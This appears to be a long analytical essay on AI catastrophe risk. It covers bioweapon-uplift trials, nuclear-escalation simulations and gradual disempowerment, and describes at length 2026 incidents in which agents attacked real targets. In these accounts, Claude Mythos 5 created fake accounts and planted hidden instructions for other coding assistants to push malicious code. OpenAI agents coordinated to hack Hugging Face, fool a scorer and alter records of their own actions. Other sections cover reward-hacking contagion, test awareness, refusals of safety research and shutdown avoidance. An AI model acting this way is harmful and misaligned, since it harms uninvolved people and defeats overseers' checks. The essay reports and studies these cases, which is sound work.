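The best public evidence on the second version comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given a list of goals but no human guidance. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to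 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

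This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect but not against a modest one. The participants were also novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

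Developers have since given newer models more worrying ratings. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence, found that this second judgment depended mostly on tests in which people tried to get expert-level ideas and guidance from the model and it fell short. The reliability of such a negative result depends on the testers' ability to draw out what the model can do, which many of Hong's participants had trouble doing.

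The trial and the rating are compatible because they addressed different questions. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved with older models, while Anthropic judged how much a newer model could help people with some training. The trial is still a reason for caution about any rating based on written tests, because models that did very well on biology benchmarks were of limited use to beginners in the laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative than arguing about the 2025 result.

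Cyber attacks require no laboratory work, and an AI system can do much of the work itself. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability, one level above the "High" rating given to earlier models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing the model. The rating doesn't measure how often criminals will get past those safeguards or how much damage they will do.

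The main doubt about misuse as an existential risk is that it's hard to kill everybody. A team at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, investigated whether AI could do it. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but an attacker would have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. A cyber attack alone seems even less likely to cause extinction. The evidence that AI could contribute to mass murder is therefore much stronger than the evidence that misuse could end humanity.

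### Automated escalation between states

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, governments replace soldiers with drones because drones are cheaper and spare human lives. Software coordinates the fleets, since no human commander could direct millions of machines at once. Leaders who want to look tough during negotiations program "red lines" into the fleets, so that any violation sets off an immediate counterattack. Each counterattack crosses another of the other side's red lines and triggers another counterattack. The leaders could stop the fighting, but whoever did so first would look weak.

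Nobody has observed a war like this, so researchers have run simulations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

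GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A government that tested such a model only in exercises without deadlines might wrongly conclude that it would be cautious in a real crisis.

These games all ended with a winner, though, so a model may escalate because it treats the exercise as a contest to win. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked eight models to recommend a course of action in written scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and the model that most often recommended actual use did so only 1.9% of the time. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options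 in random order, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. The language of the prompt can matter too, as the title of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) suggests.

These results make it hard to claim that language models have a settled tendency to escalate. They aren't reassuring either, because an adviser on nuclear war is unreliable if its advice depends on when it is asked. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI could still shape the assessments and options those humans receive, and these commitments don't cover conventional drones.

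As with misuse, a catastrophe of this kind would not necessarily be existential. Vermeer's team concluded that even if AI launched all 12,000-plus of the world's nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. The survivors might eventually rebuild. Automated escalation looks like a credible way for AI to make a terrible war more likely, but only an indirect way for it to end human control of the future.

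### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could permanently lose control without an attack, a war or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. They think these institutions' need for people matters more, though it is less visible. A company needs workers, who then have wages to spend on what they want. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate people and a reason not to enrage them.

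If AI systems can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Companies that insist on human staff and oversight lose business to those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people's spending has less influence on what it produces. The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies. It can also automate its police and army, replacing soldiers who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd with machines that might not refuse.

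Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax the machines and share out the proceeds, would make people dependent on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Using one institution to fix another can move the problem from one to the other. Culture might not help either. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could keep an ideology going without them.

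They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the first, people might be richer than ever but unable to steer the economy or the government. In the second, they might struggle even to feed themselves, because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy. Critch and Tsimerman's story about starvation is an extreme version of this. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but his team studied nuclear war, disease and climate change, not an economy that slowly stops growing food for people. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, argued that once humans have lost control, extinction requires neither advanced weapons nor speed, because whatever is in charge can take as long as it wants.

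The best evidence for gradual disempowerment is an analogy with "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments tend to be less accountable and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. This supports the claim that governments respond to the people they need, but it doesn't show that the effect is irresistible. Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. The analogy also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because even the richest rentier state still needs human officials and soldiers.

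There is little direct evidence. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the American economy at around 60%, roughly where it had been for a century. They propose also tracking AI's share and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which would at least show whether the process had begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an earlier stage. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they may compete with people who rely heavily on AI. If those who rely on AI outcompete others by being more efficient, while their work reflects human values less and less, humans could start to lose influence even though they still appear to be doing the jobs.

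The main objection to these scenarios is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes them for including only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have usually responded to upheaval by interpreting what is happening to them, organizing and changing course. Jedlička expects major social conflict well before very advanced AI arrives, possibly set off by the mere expectation of it.

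This is a good criticism of the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a less convincing reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička claims only that more futures are possible than the scenarios allow. Resistance also depends on leverage, since a strike works when the employer needs the strikers and a revolt works when the army hesitates. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, people would have to resist early, while life might still be getting better for many of them. The least certain part of the argument is whether the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing decisions to machines isn't enough to make it permanent, because people might keep the power to take those decisions back.

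### The human frailty objection

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an objection from press interviews and commentary that they call the argument from human frailty. If the danger comes from terrorists, reckless generals and greedy companies, the objection goes, we may not need a special theory of AI catastrophe. One expert they cite blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". "Frailty" here includes ignorance, carelessness and malice, and the failings of organizations, such as a regulator that serves its own interests.

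In this version of the argument, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty. Reducing those frailties would therefore reduce the risk, and society already has good reasons to do so. So there is little need to spend much on superintelligence or AI takeover scenarios.

Much of this is sensible. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons and better surveillance for new diseases, which would help whatever the source of the threat. But Swoboda and colleagues argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because having a good reason to fix human failings doesn't make other research unnecessary. Research on the extreme scenarios may be needed to find out which failings matter most.

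They also question whether frailty is always involved. Several research groups working separately could each publish harmless results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to foresee this was itself a frailty, but then every harm from any technology is due to human frailty, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to do. And if people are as frail as the argument implies, they may not be able to correct themselves well enough. Leading experts disagree so widely about AI that at least some of them must be badly wrong.

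Gradual disempowerment is a hard case for the objection. A company that replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so isn't being stupid or malicious, and it may go bankrupt otherwise. Even if the overall result counts as a collective frailty, it has no familiar remedy. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

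## What have AI systems done that bears on the question?

Until 2026, people who worried about misaligned AI had mostly toy examples to cite, such as the tomato-watering agent that put a bucket over its head. That year, AI agents attacked real people and companies unconnected to their tasks, and investigators published detailed accounts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote along the way. Words like "believed" and "wanted" in such accounts describe that reasoning and the behaviour that went with it.

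### An attack on a real developer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the hacking skills of new models. In one kind of test, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of these tests, which AISI had run 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

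In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It submitted the code to the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, and created several fake accounts to press for approval. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

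AISI had made such an attack easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access, turning off the usual safeguards against hacking, and not telling the agents to stay off the internet. Mythos 5 also called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding of the rules. In August, AISI's researchers didn't yet know "to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

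### Replaying the attack

AISI investigated this in October. Models can handle only so much text at once, so during a long task they periodically write a summary of their work and continue from that. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

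After about four added details, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 details, it still carried out or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in three of 25 runs. The prohibition usually worked, which suggests that Mythos 5 was not determined to harm the maintainer, but evidence that a real person would suffer didn't stop it.

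Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as bait left by the test's designers, but many human developers keep such files. It took dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic released it in June 2026. All of the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and less capable Claude models produced fewer of them, so lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. They call it "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, though they admit that their evidence about training is indirect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had given a similar diagnosis, citing motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm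 in pursuit of a narrow task, and poor operational security.

Mythos 5 was not the only model to act inconsistently with its answers. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three models, all Claude models. Still, the AISI results weaken the reassurance from answers like the one GPT-4o gave when Thorstad asked it about giving people tumours to speed up cancer research. They suggest that a model can answer such a question correctly and still act differently in the middle of a long, difficult task.

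Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge, and the model could then try to attack someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
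| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be hard to carry out. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead with one. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because it ran out of room for text before finishing most of its runs.

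GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real. But the attacks broke the rules of its task either way, and Mythos 5 had made the same claim about real people in July. Models also sometimes mistake ordinary work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that this happened in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model writes that nothing is real.

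### The Hugging Face attack

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a test (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Gowers admits that when he began his essay on extinction risk, he had been too lazy to read about the incident in any detail and didn't know about "some of its more disturbing aspects".

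OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate its agents' behavior. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test whether they could exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw that an agent had to use didn't actually offer a way in.

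Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed one another's activity on a service they all used to download software. One agent set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents eventually joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to generate the answers that would count as success. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

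The agents broke into another company's systems to get around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

The agents' cooperation is one of the more disturbing parts of the incident. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of the recipients passed work on. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that the group could learn from the results. Agents also recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Some of them looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, though in the cases investigators saw, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

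OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. It had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent" and has since deactivated. The incident may therefore be a poor guide to how released models usually behave, but it is better evidence about OpenAI's oversight. Jackson and Ford report that one OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and that another found related activity in June. The break-in happened on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

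The outside investigation had serious limits. Its three members had six days on OpenAI's premises to study around 1,300 very long transcripts, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and didn't give them access to the unreleased model. Greenblatt said their understanding of the aims of the agents they were studying "shifted greatly" when they received fuller data near the end. The message board and the attack are well documented, but those agents' motives are less certain.

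### Cheating that spreads

An incident like this can't show how much the agents influenced one another, because nobody can rerun it without the message board. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this influence directly in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code, one of which contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules.

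When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, agents worked in teams and could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents might copy a cheat marked as accepted because they take the label as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when it was marked as rejected, so the label mattered. Seeing the method also mattered. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When agents working alone read one extra sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 out of 68 cheated.

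Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it had already been marked as accepted. This might be one reason not to rely on well-behaved agents to restrain the others.

The cheating didn't always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. The models' weights never changed, so the experiments show that what agents read strongly affected their behaviour, rather than that their goals changed in a lasting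 way.

The 94% figure also comes from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Vaid used for about four-fifths of the agents. Seeing an accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model in the study, though by different amounts. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that Claude models in general resist bad examples.

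### What the agents were after

The July attacks refute the claim that misaligned behaviour is only theoretical. Agents did harmful things in the real world that no developer had asked for, and some wrote that those things were wrong. A sceptic can rightly reply that none of this looks like an attempt to take over. The agents were trying to pass tests, and neither investigation attributed the attacks to a stable, hostile goal.

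Part of the Hugging Face attack resembles instrumental convergence, since the agents sought access and recruits as a means to a score. But some of them ended their own runs for the sake of the group, which one would not expect of agents that put staying switched on first. A group of agents could still be dangerous even if its members cared little about their own survival. The incident lasted only days, though, so it provides little evidence of whether agents would pursue a shared aim across different settings or over a long time.

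A narrow aim doesn't limit the damage either. Mythos 5 had nothing against the maintainer, and Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence had nothing against the person who asked it to solve a mathematical problem. How much harm such a system does depends on what it can do and what stands in its way. Some critics think the discussion of AI's goals misses a more practical lesson about security. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that people worried about extinction concentrate on alignment and neglect failed security controls. His example is an OpenAI agent that got into a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI told the government almost three months later. Better security would surely have prevented some of these incidents, but weak security is only part of the explanation, because the models in AISI's replays had the same opportunities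 and used them at very different rates.

The cases are also unrepresentative. Vaid's agents couldn't pass honestly, many of the Hugging Face agents had impossible tasks, and AISI's scenarios began after repeated failure. They are good evidence of what some models do when honest work fails, but not of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious. This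 is real evidence that such incidents are rare, but four in 481 million isn't the chance that a model will misbehave when it can, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four cases.

### Good behaviour under test

The most encouraging result in AISI's investigation is that the figure fell from 60% in Mythos 5 to almost zero in its successor, Mythos 5.1, and in Opus 5.5. If Anthropic's training caused the drop, it was a large improvement in a few months.

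The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

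If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behavior is weak evidence of good intentions, because a model hiding bad intentions would behave well too. The suspicion itself isn't evidence of bad intentions, since a model with good values could also notice that a scenario looked artificial. Bad behavior is more informative, at least if the model thinks its actions have real effects.

Other tests have looked for sabotage, which is closer to what people fear from a scheming system. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Two of the Claude models often refused to help with the research, but open refusal is much easier to deal with than secret sabotage. Google reported a similar result in October 2026, in *Developing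 Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it had tried to game its grading. These findings are evidence against the idea that today's models take every chance to undermine their developers, but they are weaker evidence against the possibility that a system would wait for a better chance.

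Even if a model doesn't suspect that it is being tested, clean results can miss rare failures. Opus 5.5 completed 300 of AISI's simulated runs without trying to deliver malicious code. If it would do so in 1% of such situations, and the runs were independent, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no attempts in 300 runs. For a model that companies use millions of times, a 1% rate would mean a great many attacks. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* makes the more general point that testing what a model will do is much harder than testing what it can do. No number of clean runs can show that a model would never break into a system, whereas a single successful break-in is enough to show that it can.

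Tests can still catch problems that matter, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it fell short in alignment tests. Using tests to show that a model is safe is harder. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed that judgment in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's conclusion is reassuring about the models it considered, but it gives much less reason for confidence in their successors, because AI companies are working to make models more capable.

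## Would machines lack the motive or the means to harm us?

Many people wouldn't worry even about AI systems far more capable than today's, because they think a machine would have no reason to hurt anyone, or no way to do it. These are usually the first objections people think of. Most are partly right, though some contradict each other.

### AI has no wants

In his unreleased conversation with Yudkowsky, Gowers argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and he doubted that it had any. Even if he was right, a machine can pursue a target without wanting anything, as a heat-seeking missile does. The pilot it is chasing can't predict its path, but he can predict where it will end up, because it corrects its course whenever he turns or dives.

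A system steers toward an outcome if it reaches roughly the same result from many starting points and finds another route when something blocks the first. Such steering is enough to make a system dangerous, whether or not it has an inner life. AI agents already steer this way over short periods, as Mythos 5 did when it tried several ways of getting its malicious code accepted.

A better version of the objection accepts that machines pursue goals but denies that they pursue them very far. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that "goal" covers two different things. Evolved creatures have a sense of self, a deep impulse to preserve it, and drives that persist in every setting, while digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on the context. He draws a similar distinction for deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is fooling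 anything, but its genes benefit because moths that fool predators leave more offspring. A deployed language model has no such stake in whether anyone believes it.

Boudry quotes the AI veteran Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would just "sit there waiting for some input from us". In October, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan about what could be concluded from the rogue-agent incidents, and he still thought the doomers were wrong (*AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*).

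A model does nothing unless someone runs it, but companies run agents on long tasks, and an agent may need only one instruction to begin. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started with only a test to solve, and they broke in even though none of them had an evolutionary stake in the result. Boudry himself says that the mere appearance of deception can be worrying enough if AI systems can mimic deceptive humans.

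Boudry's argument is stronger when he asks whether these systems are coherent enough to count as agents. Séb Krier of Google criticized the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that advanced AI must arrive as a single entity with its own drives. The group answered that people inside the AI companies also talk about drives, because it is "useful and predictive", and that its scenario included many AIs with many different goals. Boudry replies that this misreads Krier, who was asking whether any single system has goals coherent enough to make it one agent. What looks like one system may be dozens of models that software calls up briefly for separate jobs.

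The evidence on this is mixed. In Vaid's experiments, the effect of seeing a cheat nearly disappeared when a new agent took over, which fits Boudry's picture. But the Hugging Face attack shows that a loose collection of short-lived agents can pursue a common goal. Agents are also working for longer. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites estimates that the length of software tasks leading systems can finish with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. To finish a long task, a system has to keep to an aim throughout, though that isn't the same as having a lasting drive.

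Boudry also compares AI developers to dog breeders, who for millennia picked the animals they liked without knowing any genetics. He concedes that choosing by outward behavior has risks. The comparison understates them, because a model that can recognize a test might behave well in order to pass it, which a dog doesn't do when a breeder inspects it.

Boudry gives good reasons not to expect ambition, resentment or a survival instinct from a machine that never evolved. We still don't know whether training can produce aims that persist across very different situations, and that question has little to do with whether machines want things the way humans do.

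### People can switch it off

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This is a good safeguard for a single system in a laboratory, because a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until computers run it, and those computers need electricity. OpenAI, for example, deactivated the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

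The usual reply to the claim that machines would lack a motive to harm us is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. That doesn't give it the means to prevent a shutdown, since software can't physically stop someone from unplugging the computer it runs on. But it might not need to if it can avoid giving anyone a reason to shut it down.

An off switch is useful only if the people in charge know when to use it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe AI agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies by July. They write that several secret AI "civilizations" started, were wiped out and started again over the summer. They campaign against building superintelligence, so they naturally choose vivid words. But if their account is right, ending the agents' runs was easy and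 didn't solve the problem, because new agents took up the same activity.

A more capable system might give people no reason for suspicion. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in 2025, the AI waits until people think they have solved alignment before exterminating them. By then it has cured most diseases and ended poverty, and the Dow Jones index has passed one million. Pinker (2026) retells this ending with some scorn in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Whatever one thinks of the extermination, nobody in that world would have wanted to switch the AI off beforehand.

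An AI system becomes much harder to switch off once an economy depends on it. Every part of an electricity grid can be switched off too, but no government could leave the whole grid off for a month. Suppose that hospitals, banks and power companies in dozens of countries all run copies of the same model, and an engineer finds signs that it is misaligned. With no single switch, every operator would have to shut down its own copies on a suspicion that could turn out to be wrong, and some patients might die as a result. A company or country that kept its copies running would gain an advantage over those that stopped.

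If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer can't take it back. According to Noema's essay, limits on open release make sense for someone trying to prevent an AI network that humans can't control, but they might also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

A sceptic can answer that societies could prepare for this. Hospitals could keep staff who know how to work without the model, and important services could use several unrelated models so that one could fail without stopping everything. These measures would help, but somebody has to pay for them before there is an emergency, and businesses often cut spare capacity to save money. The off switch is a good reason to be relaxed about an isolated system, but people can safely switch off a system that everyone relies on only if they have built backups and kept them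 working.

### A truly intelligent system would know better

Socrates argues in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody knowingly does wrong, and Kant thought the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. Someone who agrees with them may expect a superintelligence to be good. If there are moral truths that reasoning can discover, a better reasoner should know more of them, including that it is wrong to kill people or rule them against their will.

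The standard reply is that a system can understand morality without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis allows. David Hume similarly wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Kant's followers answer that anyone with such a preference has failed to reason properly. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two centuries, so relying on either side being right would be reckless.

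Evidence from today's models supports Hume's view. Most of the models in AISI's replays could say that an attack would harm real people, but often continued it anyway. Those models are far from superintelligent, and one could still hope that deeper understanding would change their behaviour.

Clever people don't always follow moral arguments either. Gowers remembers hearing that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* without becoming a vegetarian. He avoided reading it because he suspected he might have to act on it, and he went on eating meat "feeling only slightly uncomfortable about it". He eventually cut down because of climate change.

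Even if greater intelligence did bring goodness, people might not like the result. A machine that acted on moral truth might conclude that people can't be trusted with power over other animals or over the future, and act on that conclusion. Gowers remarks that the nicer we are to animals, the easier it is to hope that a superhuman AI might be nice to us, though he adds that this hope isn't necessarily realistic. A machine that permanently took decisions away from people for their own good would still disempower them.

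Developers may succeed in training AI systems to behave morally, and intelligence could help, since a more intelligent system is less likely to misunderstand what they ask for. But people's safety would then depend on the training, and they would have to judge whether it had worked.

### It learned its values from us

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of kindness, moral argument and disapproval of murder. It would be strange if they learned none of the values in it. Grace's comparison between learning values and learning faces supports this hope, and is a good reply to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a mind with nothing human in it.

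But human writing also describes fraud, blackmail and war, and a model has to learn about these to predict the text. People with human values commit all three. The objector can reply that after training a model to imitate human writing, developers train it toward a particular character, much better behaved than the average author. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios, although some of the improvement may come from the models recognizing the tests.

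The Hugging Face attack suggests a different problem, which is that a system could learn a great deal from people and still do something terrible, as people sometimes do for their friends. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, the agents debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for the group. They behaved more like loyal gang members than like something alien. Loyalty and self-sacrifice are human ideals, and here they helped the attack succeed, whether or not those agents had values in a deep sense.

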